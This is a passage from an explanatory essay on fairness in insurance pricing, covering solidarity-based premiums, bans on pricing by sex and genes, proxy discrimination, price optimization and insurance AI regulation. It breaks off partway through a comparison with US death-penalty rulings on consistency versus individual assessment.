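
With α at 0.5, H is $1,440 and the low-risk premium is $720. These premiums differ from expected claims by $320 and $160, which gives a smaller sum of squares than the break-even premiums' difference of $267 in each group. But they bring in an average of $1,080 per driver, when the average driver costs $1,000. The method allows this because its solvency condition sets a minimum for what the insurer collects but no maximum.

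| Pricing method | Low-risk premium | High-risk premium | Surplus per driver if everyone stays | Does the low-risk group stay? | Result per remaining driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own expected claims | $400 | $1,600 | $0 | Yes | $0 |
| One pooled price | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | No | $600 loss |
| α = 0.5, break-even | $667 | $1,333 | $0 | Yes | $0 |
| α = 0.5, least squares | $720 | $1,440 | $80 | No | $160 loss |

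The insurer would not actually collect the surplus in the last row, because the low-risk drivers cancel at $720. It then loses $160 on every remaining driver. The optimization doesn't account for customers leaving, although insurers cite that possibility as one of the main reasons for pricing by risk. A regulator could avoid the problem here by also requiring the insurer to break even. α could then rise to about 0.54 before the low-risk premium passed $700.

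Another problem is that both groups can pay more than they would under complete pooling when most people are low-risk. If 90% of the drivers are low-risk, the single pooled price would be $520, but with α at 0.5, the least-squares premiums are about $523 and $1,046. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example. They prove that, with two groups, the low-risk premium can't exceed the pooled price as long as the low-risk share is at most 1/(1 + α), which is two-thirds here.

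They also tested how much the rule reduces accuracy. On simulated data with large differences between men and women, the squared error rose from about 1,660 with almost no limit to about 12,800 with nearly equal premiums. On a US health insurance dataset, it stayed at 10.4 up to an α of 0.6 and was only 10.7 at 0.8. Men's and women's expected costs were presumably close already, so the rule had little to change. The method always collected enough in total, while an earlier technique for removing discrimination from premiums fell slightly short. Zhang and colleagues suggest plotting the error against α before choosing a value. A regulator could use the plot to see how much accuracy is lost at each degree of solidarity, but would still have to decide how much solidarity people are owed.

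The rule also does not limit price differences based on permitted features. If mileage is a permitted feature and the two groups of drivers differ in yearly mileage, the insurer can still charge them $400 and $1,600 at any value of α.

### How risk became individual

The belief that each customer has their own risk, which the premium should match, is fairly recent, according to Barry (2020) in *Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness*. Insurers originally assumed that they could measure risk only for a group, because they could not know what would happen to any one person. Barry read the 20th-century proceedings of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, and found actuaries slowly coming to define fairness as the scientific adjustment of premiums to "individual risks". Barry thinks this idea undermines the older one based on solidarity, and that big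 data has made the change more radical, with correct calculation replacing solidarity.

This history is compatible with the 16th-century roots that Heras and colleagues found. The principle of charging the same price for the same risk is old, but actuaries became more confident that they could closely estimate a single person's risk. According to Barry and Charpentier, insurers at first created classes and treated everyone in a class as the same. They gradually came to imagine a "perfect rate", with classes that contained only identical risks. In the 1980s, the actuarial writers De Wit and Van Eeghen argued that computers made it possible to differentiate premiums further. Any remaining subsidy between customers then began to look like a pricing error, though earlier insurers might have seen it as part of insurance's purpose.

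Barry and Charpentier use a standard formula to show what perfect classification would and would not achieve:

Var[Y] = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread, and Θ is whatever would describe a customer's risk perfectly. The last term is the part of the spread that differences in premiums can reflect. The other term is the part due to luck, which the insurer still has to bear. For the 200 drivers, Θ is the group each one belongs to. The total variance of a driver's claims is 19,000,000. Although the high-risk premium is four times the low-risk premium, differences between the groups account for only 360,000 of that variance, or less than 2%.

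Critics of actuarial fairness question whether a group's average cost is a fair price for one of its members. They say that actuarial fairness confuses the insurer's point of view with the customer's. An insurer with 10,000 low-risk drivers can expect their average claim to fall within about $56 of $400 in most years, so $400 is a sound basis for its business. But each driver will claim either nothing or $20,000, and the average describes her only as a member of a group that the insurer put together. Whether she also has her own true probability of making a claim is a separate question.

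The criticism is right that the average alone doesn't determine the price. A low-risk driver will pay up to $700 and the insurer needs $400, so any price in between leaves both better off. A premium of $400 gives the driver the whole benefit of the deal, and anyone who claims that fairness requires this has to argue for it. But the criticism doesn't support the pooled price of $1,000 either. The case for charging low-risk drivers that much still depends on the arguments about unchosen risk and access to necessities.

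### Knowing too much to insure

Better information can destroy insurance, even though it usually helps people make better decisions. Suppose neither the drivers nor the insurer knows who belongs to which group. As far as anyone can tell, all 200 drivers have the same expected claims, and each pays $1,000 for cover. Then a free test reveals each driver's group to everyone, and premiums become $400 for one group and $1,600 for the other.

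The drivers will have the same number of crashes and pay the same total as before. However, before taking the test, each of them faces an even chance of a $400 bill or a $1,600 bill, and nobody sells insurance against being put in the $1,600 group. A cautious person would rather pay $1,000 for certain. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer. If the test could predict exactly which ten drivers would crash, the insurer would have to charge those ten $20,000 each and the other 190 would need no cover, so there would be no risk left to insure.

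The test might still be worth having. A driver who learns that she is high-risk could take lessons, and a patient who learns of a genetic risk could get treatment early. People who had already signed long contracts would keep their old premiums. The harm comes from using the information to set prices before people are covered, and a law can prevent that while still letting people learn their results. But if drivers know their results and the insurer can't use them, low-risk drivers may cancel, as they did when the pooled price was too high for them.

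Herzog reports a political version of the argument, which the political scientists Torben Iversen and Philipp Rehm make in their book *Big Data and the Welfare State*. People who don't know their own risks have a selfish reason to support public insurance, since they may need it. Iversen and Rehm compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society without knowing their position in it. As data improve, low-risk people learn that they will probably pay in more than they get out. If they can also prove their low risk to a private insurer, they have less reason to vote for the shared system. Iversen and Rehm think that information is already good enough to divide up health insurance, but that public plans and anti-discrimination rules prevent this.

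Herzog, citing a review of the book, notes that the Affordable Care Act, which extended health coverage in the United States, doesn't fit this prediction well. The law shows that voters and politicians don't always act according to their own level of risk, though one law can't refute a claim about a long-term trend. Herzog also points out that the same data may show how little people chose their risks. A healthy person who sees that her low premium comes from her genes and a comfortable childhood may find it harder to believe that she deserves it. Only evidence can settle whether that makes people more generous, and self-interest could easily outweigh the effect.

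### Has big data broken up the pools?

Telematics is the most familiar attempt to price by individual behavior. Its "black box" continuously records a car's position, speed and acceleration. The reinsurer Munich Re, quoted by Barry and Charpentier, said that the European ban on pricing by sex boosted these products because insurers could now look at how someone really drives.

Tracking devices can break up an insurance pool even when drivers are free to refuse them. A reader who replied to Herzog's essay described how. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to anyone who installs a box. Of 100 low-risk drivers, 90 accept and 10 refuse because they dislike being tracked. All 100 high-risk drivers also refuse. The 110 people without a box now have average expected claims of about $1,491, so the insurer raises their premium to that amount. The 10 careful drivers who refused then pay almost as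 much as a high-risk driver is expected to claim.

For a long time insurers talked about individual pricing more than they practised it. In 2022 Barry and Charpentier reported that pricing models had not changed significantly and that new products were still at the pilot stage. They relied partly on their own earlier study of motor insurance, *Personalization as a promise* (2020). They also mention researchers who called this kind of insurance "not-yet markets". In a study of a telematics product, the same researchers had found that the insurer presented risk as a matter of individual choice. That finding is evidence of how insurers talk about fairness, but it doesn't show whether drivers without a device have had to pay more.

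Other branches of insurance seem to have gone further. Herzog writes that Iversen and Rehm show that insurers who were legally free to use more information, such as life insurers, have already divided their customers much more finely. In July 2026 Green reported that American home and car insurers were closer than ever to pricing each policyholder individually, after a surge of new data sources that year. That assessment partly reflects the view of the industry's trade group, which has an interest in persuading regulators to approve the new data.

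However, the economist Judson Boomhower, whom Green interviewed, studied how large American insurers price wildfire risk and found that some use very detailed models while others use much broader categories. Detailed models are expensive to build, and in some states getting a regulator's approval adds a lot to the cost. This suggests that competition doesn't force every insurer to divide customers as finely as the data allow, at least not quickly.

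A broad price category isn't necessarily a sign of solidarity, though. Boomhower found that insurers with broad categories deal with the resulting selection problems in underwriting, when they decide whether and on what terms to offer cover. An insurer could charge the same premium for every house it covers in a valley but refuse to cover those closest to the forest. Finding out whether data are breaking up pools therefore requires counting refusals as well as comparing prices. The owners whom Fair Inc was set up to help are some of the best evidence that better data can push people out of a market, but worse weather was also raising their premiums, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

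### What the public will accept

Surveys suggest that most people reject both extremes. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dixon and Anderson (2024) for the RAND Corporation as evidence that people accept some subsidy between customers as long as premiums still broadly reflect risk. Charging the drivers $667 and $1,333 would fit that description better than charging everyone $1,000 or charging them $400 and $1,600.

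Such findings need careful handling because people may answer differently once they know which group they are in. Someone who supports sharing in a survey might still cancel her policy when the bill arrives. Conversely, risk-based pricing can be unpopular even though many lower-risk customers pay less because of it. Insurance Times concedes that it "does not always sit comfortably with the public or the media", and mentions media coverage of older drivers' premiums.

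People seem to care about the reason for a price difference as well as its size. Chalkias and colleagues review research in which people judged a rating factor, a fact that an insurer uses to set the premium, by whether it was discriminatory, whether it had a causal link to losses, and whether the customer could control it. In one of their examples, people who frequently change address make more car insurance claims. Frequent moves might reflect an unstable life or a series of better jobs, and moving house has no obvious causal link to crashes. People also thought that customers with low incomes or few assets should get more help. People can consider a premium unfair because of the facts used to calculate it, even when it exactly matches expected claims.

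## Which facts about a person may a premium depend on?

Legislatures and courts restrict the facts that insurers may use, often while accepting that those facts predict claims. Some laws ban the use of a fact altogether. Others limit how much it can change the premium, rank it below other factors, or make insurers check how their prices affect different groups.

### Bans on using sex and genes

In the 1970s, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power deducted 14.84% more for pensions from a woman's pay than from the pay of a man on the same salary. Both would get the same monthly pension, but the department expected to pay a woman for more months because women live longer on average. Marie Manhart and other employees sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex.

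In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer couldn't require women to contribute more than men to its pension plan. The Court accepted that women live longer on average, but Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that many women die younger than the average man. These women took home less pay throughout their working lives without getting a longer retirement in return. Stevens held that because Title VII protects individuals, even a true generalization about women can't justify charging a woman more. He responded to the objection that men would now subsidize women by saying that group insurance has always mixed good and bad risks.

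Chief Justice Warren Burger, dissenting in part, objected that a pension fund can't tell in advance which women will die early, so it can only price groups. Taken alone, Stevens's argument also seems to rule out charging smokers more for life insurance, since some smokers live to 95 and the generalization behind the higher premium is false of them. The ruling made the department merge two classes into one, without giving any woman an individual assessment. Sex differs from smoking in that Congress had put sex on Title VII's list, next to race. Stevens noted that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy between races too.

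*Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) extended the rule to what retirees receive. Men and women contributed equal amounts to Arizona's plan for state employees, but its insurers paid women less per month. Nathalie Norris could expect about $320 a month, and a man with the same savings about $354. The Court held the state responsible even though private companies had calculated the rates. In both cases it declined to make pension funds compensate people for past years. Both rulings apply to employers, so an insurer that sold an annuity directly to a retiree could still use sex to set rates unless state law prevented it.

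A 2004 EU directive required equal insurance premiums for men and women, but let member states permit differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exception for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from December 21, 2012.

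The *Test-Achats* judgment is narrower than *Manhart*. The directive assumed that men and women were in comparable situations, and the judges held that an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. They did not hold that a group average can never justify charging an individual more. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the court, had gone further, arguing that insurers use sex merely as a substitute for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure, and that using sex is as unacceptable as using race.

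Insurers can partly work around such bans. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009) simulated a ban on sex-based pricing in Britain's annuity market. They found that it would move money from men to women, but that the transfer could be as little as half the amount from a simple calculation, because insurers would change the contracts they offered. For instance, an annuity that pays more in its early years appeals more to people who expect to die sooner.

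The economist Stephen McDonald compared British motor insurance quotes from before and after the ban on pricing by sex. He found signs that insurers had begun to use occupation as a stand-in for sex when pricing cover for young drivers. The Guardian reported in 2017 that the average gap between men's and women's premiums had widened from £27 to £101 since the ban. That is weaker evidence, because men's cars and mileage may account for much of the gap.

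Bans on using genetic information often cover only some kinds of insurance. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 applies to health insurers but leaves out life, disability and long-term care insurance. A health insurer therefore cannot charge a woman more because her genes raise her risk of breast cancer, but a life insurer in most states can. The ban also has a medical purpose, since people who fear higher premiums may avoid tests that would help their doctors.

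### Limits on how much a factor counts

Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has let premiums for individual health plans vary only with age, tobacco use, area and family size. Insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times what they charge a 21-year-old, and smokers at most one and a half times what they charge non-smokers. If a 21-year-old non-smoker pays $300 a month, a 64-year-old non-smoker can pay at most $900 and a 64-year-old smoker at most $1,350. Medical costs rise more steeply with age than these limits allow premiums to, so younger members subsidize older ones. Irish law goes further and requires uniform premiums within each private health plan, which *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) describes as strict equality between groups.

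One argument for letting insurers charge smokers more is that it encourages them to quit. Friedman, Schpero and Busch (2016) looked for this effect in the first year of the new insurance markets. Among smokers who faced high surcharges, insurance coverage fell by 11.6 percentage points relative to smokers who faced none, but they were no more likely to stop smoking. Federal subsidies don't cover the surcharge, so poorer smokers had to pay it themselves. Smoking is addictive, so drivers may respond more to prices than smokers do, but the result still weakens the argument that charging for a controllable risk will reduce it.

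### Ranking the factors

In 1988, California voters approved Proposition 103, which ranks the facts that determine a car insurance premium. The California Court of Appeal's *Ison v. Lara* (2026) quotes the list, which puts the driver's safety record first, annual mileage second and years of driving experience third. Optional factors rank below these, and the state's insurance commissioner may approve them if they have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss". Using any factor without approval counts as unfair discrimination, even if it predicts claims well.

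The ranking limits finer classification but doesn't forbid it. An insurer might find that the type of vehicle predicts claims better than mileage does, but mileage must still count for more. The ranking also favors what drivers do over who they are, though not entirely. State regulations forbid insurers to use age but require them to use years of driving experience, which young drivers cannot have many of.

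Marital status has been an optional factor since 1996. Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers asked the courts to make the commissioner withdraw it, alleging that they paid about $56 to $100 more than married drivers because of it. They argued that Proposition 103 requires insurers to obey the state's civil rights law, which has listed marital status since 2005. They didn't dispute that marital status is related to risk.

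In July 2026, the court rejected their claim two to one. The majority relied on a clause under which the civil rights law gives no right that another law limits, and counted the older insurance regulation as such a law. Justice Tucher, dissenting, thought the civil rights law prevailed because voters had chosen to bind insurers to civil rights law, including its later amendments. The judges disagreed about which law prevails, and neither opinion establishes whether the factor is fair.

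Two months later the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, who had defended the regulation in court, proposed abolishing the factor. "The price of your auto insurance should be based on how you drive," he said in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). The change is still a proposal, and his successor, Jane Kim, may have to decide what to do with it. Jergler (2026) reports in *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms* that she will review Lara's changes to insurance regulation.

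### What makes a factor objectionable?

Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103, defends it by saying that premiums should depend on "factors within a person's control". His organization, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, supported the unmarried drivers in court. On this view, sex and genes are objectionable because nobody chooses them, but nobody chooses their age either, and most insurers use it. One answer is that anyone who lives long enough will be both young and old, so an age-based premium partly moves costs from one time of life to another, while a sex-based premium usually burdens the same people throughout their lives.

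People's control over such facts is also a matter of degree. They usually choose to marry but not to be widowed, and Consumer Watchdog reports that three major insurers charge widows more than married drivers. Most American states let car insurers use credit history, though California, Massachusetts and Hawaii do not. Ruth, who missed two loan payments while in hospital, could pay more to insure her car because she had been ill. Postcode is also only partly a choice, including for people who live in disaster-prone areas.

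Critics also object to factors that predict claims without causing them. This objection is fairly weak for postcode, because heavy traffic and car theft raise claims on a street whoever lives there. It is stronger for credit scores, which the US Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 predict car insurance claims, though it couldn't establish why. Marriage might make people drive more carefully, or careful people might be more likely to marry, and insurers can't tell which from a table of claims by marital status.

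Car insurers in California, which no longer lets them use sex in pricing, also disagreed about which sex was the higher risk. According to Consumer Watchdog, tests by the Consumer Federation of America found that GEICO almost always treated women as the higher risk, while State Farm almost never did. If sex had a strong causal link to crashes, the two companies should have agreed, though they may have different customers.

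But the causal test can't explain the ban on genetic information, since genes do cause disease. Privacy explains it better, because a genetic test reveals something intimate about a person and about relatives who never agreed to it. The same objection applies to credit records and, more weakly, to marital status, while hardly anyone minds an insurer knowing their age.

A different objection is that some factors carry past injustice into present prices. A statute could ban race for this reason even if race predicted claims. In the United States, the objection also applies to postcodes, because officials and lenders helped to segregate cities and long denied mortgages in Black neighborhoods. Marital status has a similar problem. The Consumer Federation found that Californian insurers' surcharges for unmarried people affect 70% of Black drivers but fewer than half of white drivers. These figures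 come from campaigners, but they reflect marriage rates, which are easy to check against a census.

This last objection is hard to limit, because income, education, occupation and home ownership all reflect past injustice to some extent. According to Consumer Watchdog's *California Moves to Curtail Job and Education-Based Auto Insurance Discrimination*, a state investigation in 2019 found premiums up to 25% higher for less educated drivers in poorer postcodes, mostly in communities of color. A law that removed every such factor would leave little besides the driving record, which itself depends partly on where the police patrol.

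The four complaints apply to different factors, and all four apply to credit scores to some degree. Age is the easiest factor to defend, since it is not very private and does not permanently set one group apart. Postcode and marital status are harder cases. Much depends on whether the insurer uses them because the street or the marriage itself affects the risk, or as proxies for something else.

### When a permitted fact stands in for a forbidden one

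A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden one. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers in group A and 100 in group B, and the law forbids it to use group membership. Half of the customers drive vans and half drive cars. Of the 100 van drivers, 80 belong to group B. Expected claims are $500 for each van driver in group A and $1,000 for each van driver in group B.

The insurer could delete the group column and train its model on the rest. The model then learns the average cost of a van driver. If X is the permitted feature, D is the group and Y is the amount claimed, the premium is

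premium(x) = Σ E[Y | X = x, D = d] × P(D = d | X = x)

where the sum runs over both groups. For a van this is 0.2 × $500 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $900. Group B's higher costs make up most of that figure, although the model never saw who belonged to group B.

Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and colleagues (2022) proposed a different average in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*. Their premium keeps the same expected claims but weights them by each group's share of all customers:

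premium(x) = Σ E[Y | X = x, D = d] × P(D = d)

For a van, this gives 0.5 × $500 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $750. Driving a van no longer changes the weight on group B, so the van can't serve as a clue to the driver's group.

To see how this affects everyone else, suppose car drivers have expected claims of $300 each in group A and $600 each in group B.

| Customers | Number | Expected claims each | Premium with group deleted | "Discrimination-free" premium |
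|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, van | 20 | $500 | $900 | $750 |
| Group B, van | 80 | $1,000 | $900 | $750 |
| Group A, car | 80 | $300 | $360 | $450 |
| Group B, car | 20 | $600 | $360 | $450 |
| Average, group A | 100 | $340 | $468 | $510 |
| Average, group B | 100 | $920 | $792 | $690 |
| Total | 200 | $126,000 | $126,000 | $120,000 |

In both groups, a van driver costs the insurer five-thirds as much as a car driver. When the insurer deletes the group column, its van premium is two and a half times its car premium. The weighted premium restores the ratio of five-thirds, so van drivers pay extra only for the van's effect on risk.

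However, the method's premiums total $6,000 less than expected claims, so the insurer has to raise each one by 5% to break even. The premiums also depend on which population's group shares the insurer uses. If group B made up 70% of the country and the insurer used national shares, the van premium would be $850.

Competition causes more trouble. If a rival deletes the group column and offers car drivers $360, they will leave the first insurer, which then loses $150 on each van driver. The method therefore probably needs a law that binds every company.

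The insurer must also know which group each customer belongs to, at least for enough customers to estimate the costs, which is awkward when the law discourages it from asking. Boonen and colleagues note that many European insurers stopped collecting customers' sex after the EU ban. Customers may also not want to tell an insurer their ethnicity, even to make prices fairer.

Group B still pays $180 more on average than group A because more of its members drive vans, and some critics will object to this gap. If they drive delivery vans because employers kept them out of office jobs, the premium passes on the effects of that exclusion. Statistical parity, which for premiums means equal averages in the two groups, would remove the gap. But then someone in group A who drives a car would have to pay a premium even further above her expected claims of $300. The term "discrimination-free" is too strong,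 because the formula only prevents one feature from standing in for another.

The formula also leaves open how to measure the similarity between two policyholders. Boonen and colleagues suggest that expected loss could be the measure. The expected losses of van drivers from A and B differ by $500 if the insurer includes group membership and are identical if it doesn't. The ban already determines which of these figures the insurer may legally use.

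In tests by Boonen and colleagues, a machine-learning method called XGBoost predicted claims more accurately than a traditional actuarial model but widened the fairness gaps. One adjustment did best on fairness between groups and another on fairness to individuals, so they built a program that searches for compromises between accuracy and three kinds of fairness. Such a search can rule out premiums that are worse than another option in every respect, but someone still has to choose among the rest.

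In a Federal Trade Commission study, adding credit scores to a pricing model raised predicted risk by an average of 10% for Black drivers and 4.2% for Hispanic drivers. When the commission controlled for race, ethnicity and income, the increases were still 8.9% and 3.5%. Most of the effect therefore came from differences within each group, and only a small part came from the scores acting as a proxy for those traits. The scores are more than a disguise for race, but critics can still object that past injustice may be why Black drivers' scores are lower.

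Under European guidance, insurers may use some features that correlate with a forbidden one. After *Test-Achats*, the European Commission advised that motor insurers could still charge more for powerful engines, though more men drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. Occupation is a harder case, because some jobs involve more driving while others mainly indicate the driver's sex.

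### Testing the results

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, regulates outcomes as well as inputs. It bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit histories and purchasing habits, or algorithms that use those data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other traits. Using data that correlate with race breaks the law only if it also produces a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, beyond what the group's losses and costs can reasonably explain.

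With the group column deleted, group B pays an average of $792 and group A pays $468. Their expected claims are $920 and $340, so the premiums differ by less than the expected claims do. The insurer would probably pass a test based on these averages, even though its van premium uses the van as a proxy for group. Such a test can detect prices that exceed the risk, but it leaves in place a disadvantage that claims data support.

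In 2017, the news organization ProPublica reported a disparity that such a test could have examined. It compared car premiums across postcodes in four states with the average cost of accidents there. Some insurers charged about 30% more in mostly minority areas than in whiter areas with similar accident costs. Insurers disputed the method, and an area's average cost does omit differences between companies' customers. Still, comparing premiums with claims is the right approach, because a difference in premiums alone could reflect discrimination or risk.

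Life insurers rarely record race, so Colorado's regulators proposed in 2023 that insurers estimate it from customers' names and addresses. Each company would then check whether approval rates or prices differed noticeably between the estimated groups. The estimates are often wrong for individuals, and these errors tend to hide real differences between groups, so a small measured gap would be weak evidence that a model is fair.

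### Charging people for their loyalty

Premiums can also depend on facts unrelated to claims. Suppose two customers each have expected claims of $900, but one compares prices every year and the other has renewed for twelve years without comparing them. An insurer that can predict this might charge the first $950 and the second $1,150. This practice, known in the United States as price optimization, violates even the view that premiums should follow each person's own risk, because customers with the same risk pay different premiums. A prediction model makes it easier, since records that help predict crashes can also help predict who will tolerate a higher bill.

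West Virginia warned insurers about price optimization in an October 2026 bulletin, which the West Virginia Offices of the Insurance Commissioner lists under the heading "Unfair Discrimination in Rating". *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Erin Hunter, wrote that some home and car insurers might be using it. Eleven other states had issued similar warnings more than ten years earlier. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, replied that no American property or casualty insurer does this, and State Farm denied doing it. Hunter has not explained what led to the warning, so it is weak evidence that the practice has returned.

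In Britain the evidence was much stronger. The Financial Conduct Authority found that six million loyal home and motor customers were paying high prices in 2018, and would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. Since January 2022, it has forbidden insurers to quote a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. Insurers may still vary prices by risk. The rule comes at some cost to customers who used to get introductory discounts by switching every year.

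### Rules for insurers' AI systems

Most of these laws apply to a premium whether an actuary or an AI system calculates it. American regulators have mainly added duties to document and supervise the systems. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state regulators, issued a model bulletin that asks insurers for a written program to govern their AI, including systems they buy from other companies. Roughly half the states had adopted it by 2025. New York went further in July 2024, telling insurers to check whether outside data act as proxies for protected traits and to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Colorado introduced rules on governing AI for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025.

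The California Department of Insurance is still gathering information before it decides whether it needs further standards for AI in insurance. Its *2026 Press Releases* (2026) announced an effort to establish consumer safeguards on November 13, 2026. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) gives December 15 as the date of a public workshop and December 30 as the deadline for insurers to answer a survey.

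The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as "high-risk". Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of the training data and make human oversight possible, and insurers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using them. Under the 2024 text, these duties start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027. Car and home insurance are not on the high-risk list, but the ban on pricing by sex still covers them. In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority issued an opinion explaining how existing insurance law applies to AI in these kinds of insurance.

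## Do courts require equal treatment or individual assessment?

Insurance laws mostly determine which facts about a person insurers may use. Courts also have to decide whether a decision-maker may apply one rule to everyone or must consider each person's case individually. They have reached different answers for murder trials, disability benefits and credit scores.

### Death sentences in the United States

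American judges have faced the conflict most openly in deciding whom a state may execute. In 1971 the Supreme Court let juries choose between death and prison without any standards. Justice John Harlan wrote that nobody seemed able to list in advance the features of a murder that call for death. The Court reversed itself in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) and overturned three death sentences, with each of the five justices in the majority giving separate reasons. Justice Potter Stewart compared the sentences to being struck by lightning, because the courts had condemned only a random handful of the many people who had committed equally bad crimes.

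At least 35 states then rewrote their laws. Georgia let juries choose the sentence but allowed death for murder only if they found at least one of ten listed aggravating circumstances, such as killing for money. North Carolina made the death sentence mandatory for first-degree murder.

In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Georgia's death penalty law. On the same day, in *Woodson v. North Carolina*, the Court struck down an automatic death sentence because it treated everyone convicted of the crime as part of "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The justices in the plurality also doubted that such a law would be consistent in practice, since jurors who think death too harsh often acquit someone they believe is guilty.

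Ohio took a middle course, allowing judges to spare a defendant the death penalty only for a few listed reasons. Sandra Lockett had waited in the getaway car while another robber shot a pawnbroker, but the list did not include her minor role or her lack of intent to kill. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned her death sentence. Defendants facing the death penalty may now offer any aspect of their character or record, or any circumstance of the crime, as a reason for a lesser sentence. Four years later, in *Eddings v. Oklahoma*, the Court applied this rule to a judge who had thought the law barred him from considering a teenager's unhappy upbringing.

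*Penry v. Lynaugh*, a 1989 case from Texas, shows why a fixed set of questions can fail even when a defendant may submit any evidence. Texas jurors had to answer questions such as whether the defendant had killed deliberately and whether he would probably be dangerous in future. Johnny Penry had an intellectual disability, and his mother had abused him as a child. Jurors might have thought these facts made him less to blame, but the facts counted against him on the question about danger. The Supreme Court held that the jury needed a way to use them in his favor. Ruth's broken boiler raises the same difficulty for a model trained to predict repayment.

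### Why Scalia and Blackmun agreed, and where they parted

In *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), a prisoner argued to the U.S. Supreme Court that his judge had too much freedom to choose death and too little to choose prison. Justice Antonin Scalia thought these complaints could not both be right. The judge chooses between two sentences, so freedom to spare people for any reason is also freedom to decide who is sentenced to death. As Scalia described the precedents, a defendant could ask for mercy because of a deprived childhood or a spoiled one, and the state could not tell jurors which mattered.

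Scalia therefore announced that he would stop enforcing *Woodson* and *Lockett*. He was willing to keep *Furman*, because a punishment imposed at random might count as "unusual" under the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". But he thought an automatic death sentence for a crime that states had traditionally punished with death was neither cruel nor unusual.

Justice Harry Blackmun drew the opposite conclusion in *Callins v. Collins* (1994), dissenting when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear a Texas prisoner's appeal. He wrote that "a step toward consistency is a step away from fairness", because any rule strict enough to remove arbitrariness would also stop jurors from giving full weight to the person on trial. He considered both consistency and individual assessment essential, so he concluded that no state could carry out the death penalty constitutionally. Scalia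 answered that the Constitution expressly mentions capital crimes, and that if two demands invented by judges together forbid what the text permits, at least one of them must be wrong.

Both men believed that the demands could not be met together, but they disagreed about what to give up. Blackmun chose to give up the death penalty, which a state can do because it can imprison murderers instead. A welfare office facing the same conflict still has to decide who gets benefits.

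### Strict rules first, mercy afterwards

Justice John Paul Stevens denied that the demands conflict, because they apply at different stages. His dissent in *Walton* borrowed an image from Georgia's highest court, which had pictured all killings as a pyramid. Statutes first separate murder from lesser crimes such as manslaughter. The listed aggravating circumstances then narrow the murders to those that can be punished by death. Among the few cases left near the top, the jury may spare anyone for any reason. Stevens argued that the danger of arbitrariness depends on how many people are eligible for death when the jury's discretion begins.

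Suppose 1,000 convicted murderers are eligible for the death penalty and juries sentence 50 of them to death. Each of the 50 can point to 950 people whom juries spared. If the law instead limits eligibility to the 60 worst cases and juries again sentence 50 to death, they spare only ten. Stevens had some evidence that narrowing eligibility could make sentencing more consistent. A large study of sentencing in Georgia, led by David Baldus, had found categories of extremely serious murder for which juries consistently chose death, whatever the race of the killer or the victim.

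Scalia replied that nobody had said how near the top of the pyramid a case must be. He also thought the two stages could have been reversed. A state could list the permitted reasons for mercy, call everyone who met them "mercy eligibles", and then let jurors sentence any of those people to death for unlisted reasons. Dividing the decision in two does not explain why a state must list the reasons for death but must not list the reasons for mercy. He later called the division "an arbitrary line in the sand" in his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Buchanan v. Angelone* (1998).

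*Preserving Precedent on Capital Mitigation*, a law review essay, gives a good answer to Scalia's question about why the law treats the two kinds of reasons differently. A mistaken execution is worse than mistaken mercy, so the law tightly limits the reasons for imposing death and leaves jurors free to err on the side of life. The essay cites an estimate that about 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. The answer is weaker for a prisoner who was sentenced to death when a similar one was spared, because he can still make the complaint that Stewart made in *Furman*.

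Blackmun made a related objection to Stevens, that narrowing the class reduces the number of people exposed to arbitrary sentencing but does not protect those who remain. Jurors who may show mercy for any reason can base it on race. The Baldus study accounted for some 230 factors other than race and indicated that the jury would probably have spared one Black prisoner, Warren McCleskey, if his victim had been Black. The Court upheld his sentence anyway in 1987. Stevens's reply also depends on the first stage excluding most cases, but according to the essay, states keep adding aggravating circumstances to their lists.

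These rights to an individual hearing are narrow. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court refused to extend them to a man sentenced automatically to life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine. It has since forbidden automatic life without parole for juveniles, but most adults who face a mandatory prison term can't demand that a judge weigh their circumstances. Even for death sentences, the doctrine may be less secure than it was. In a 2022 case about the Boston Marathon bomber, Justice Clarence Thomas raised the argument in a footnote that the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment applies to the punishment itself, not to how a court reaches it.

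### When a British office has a policy

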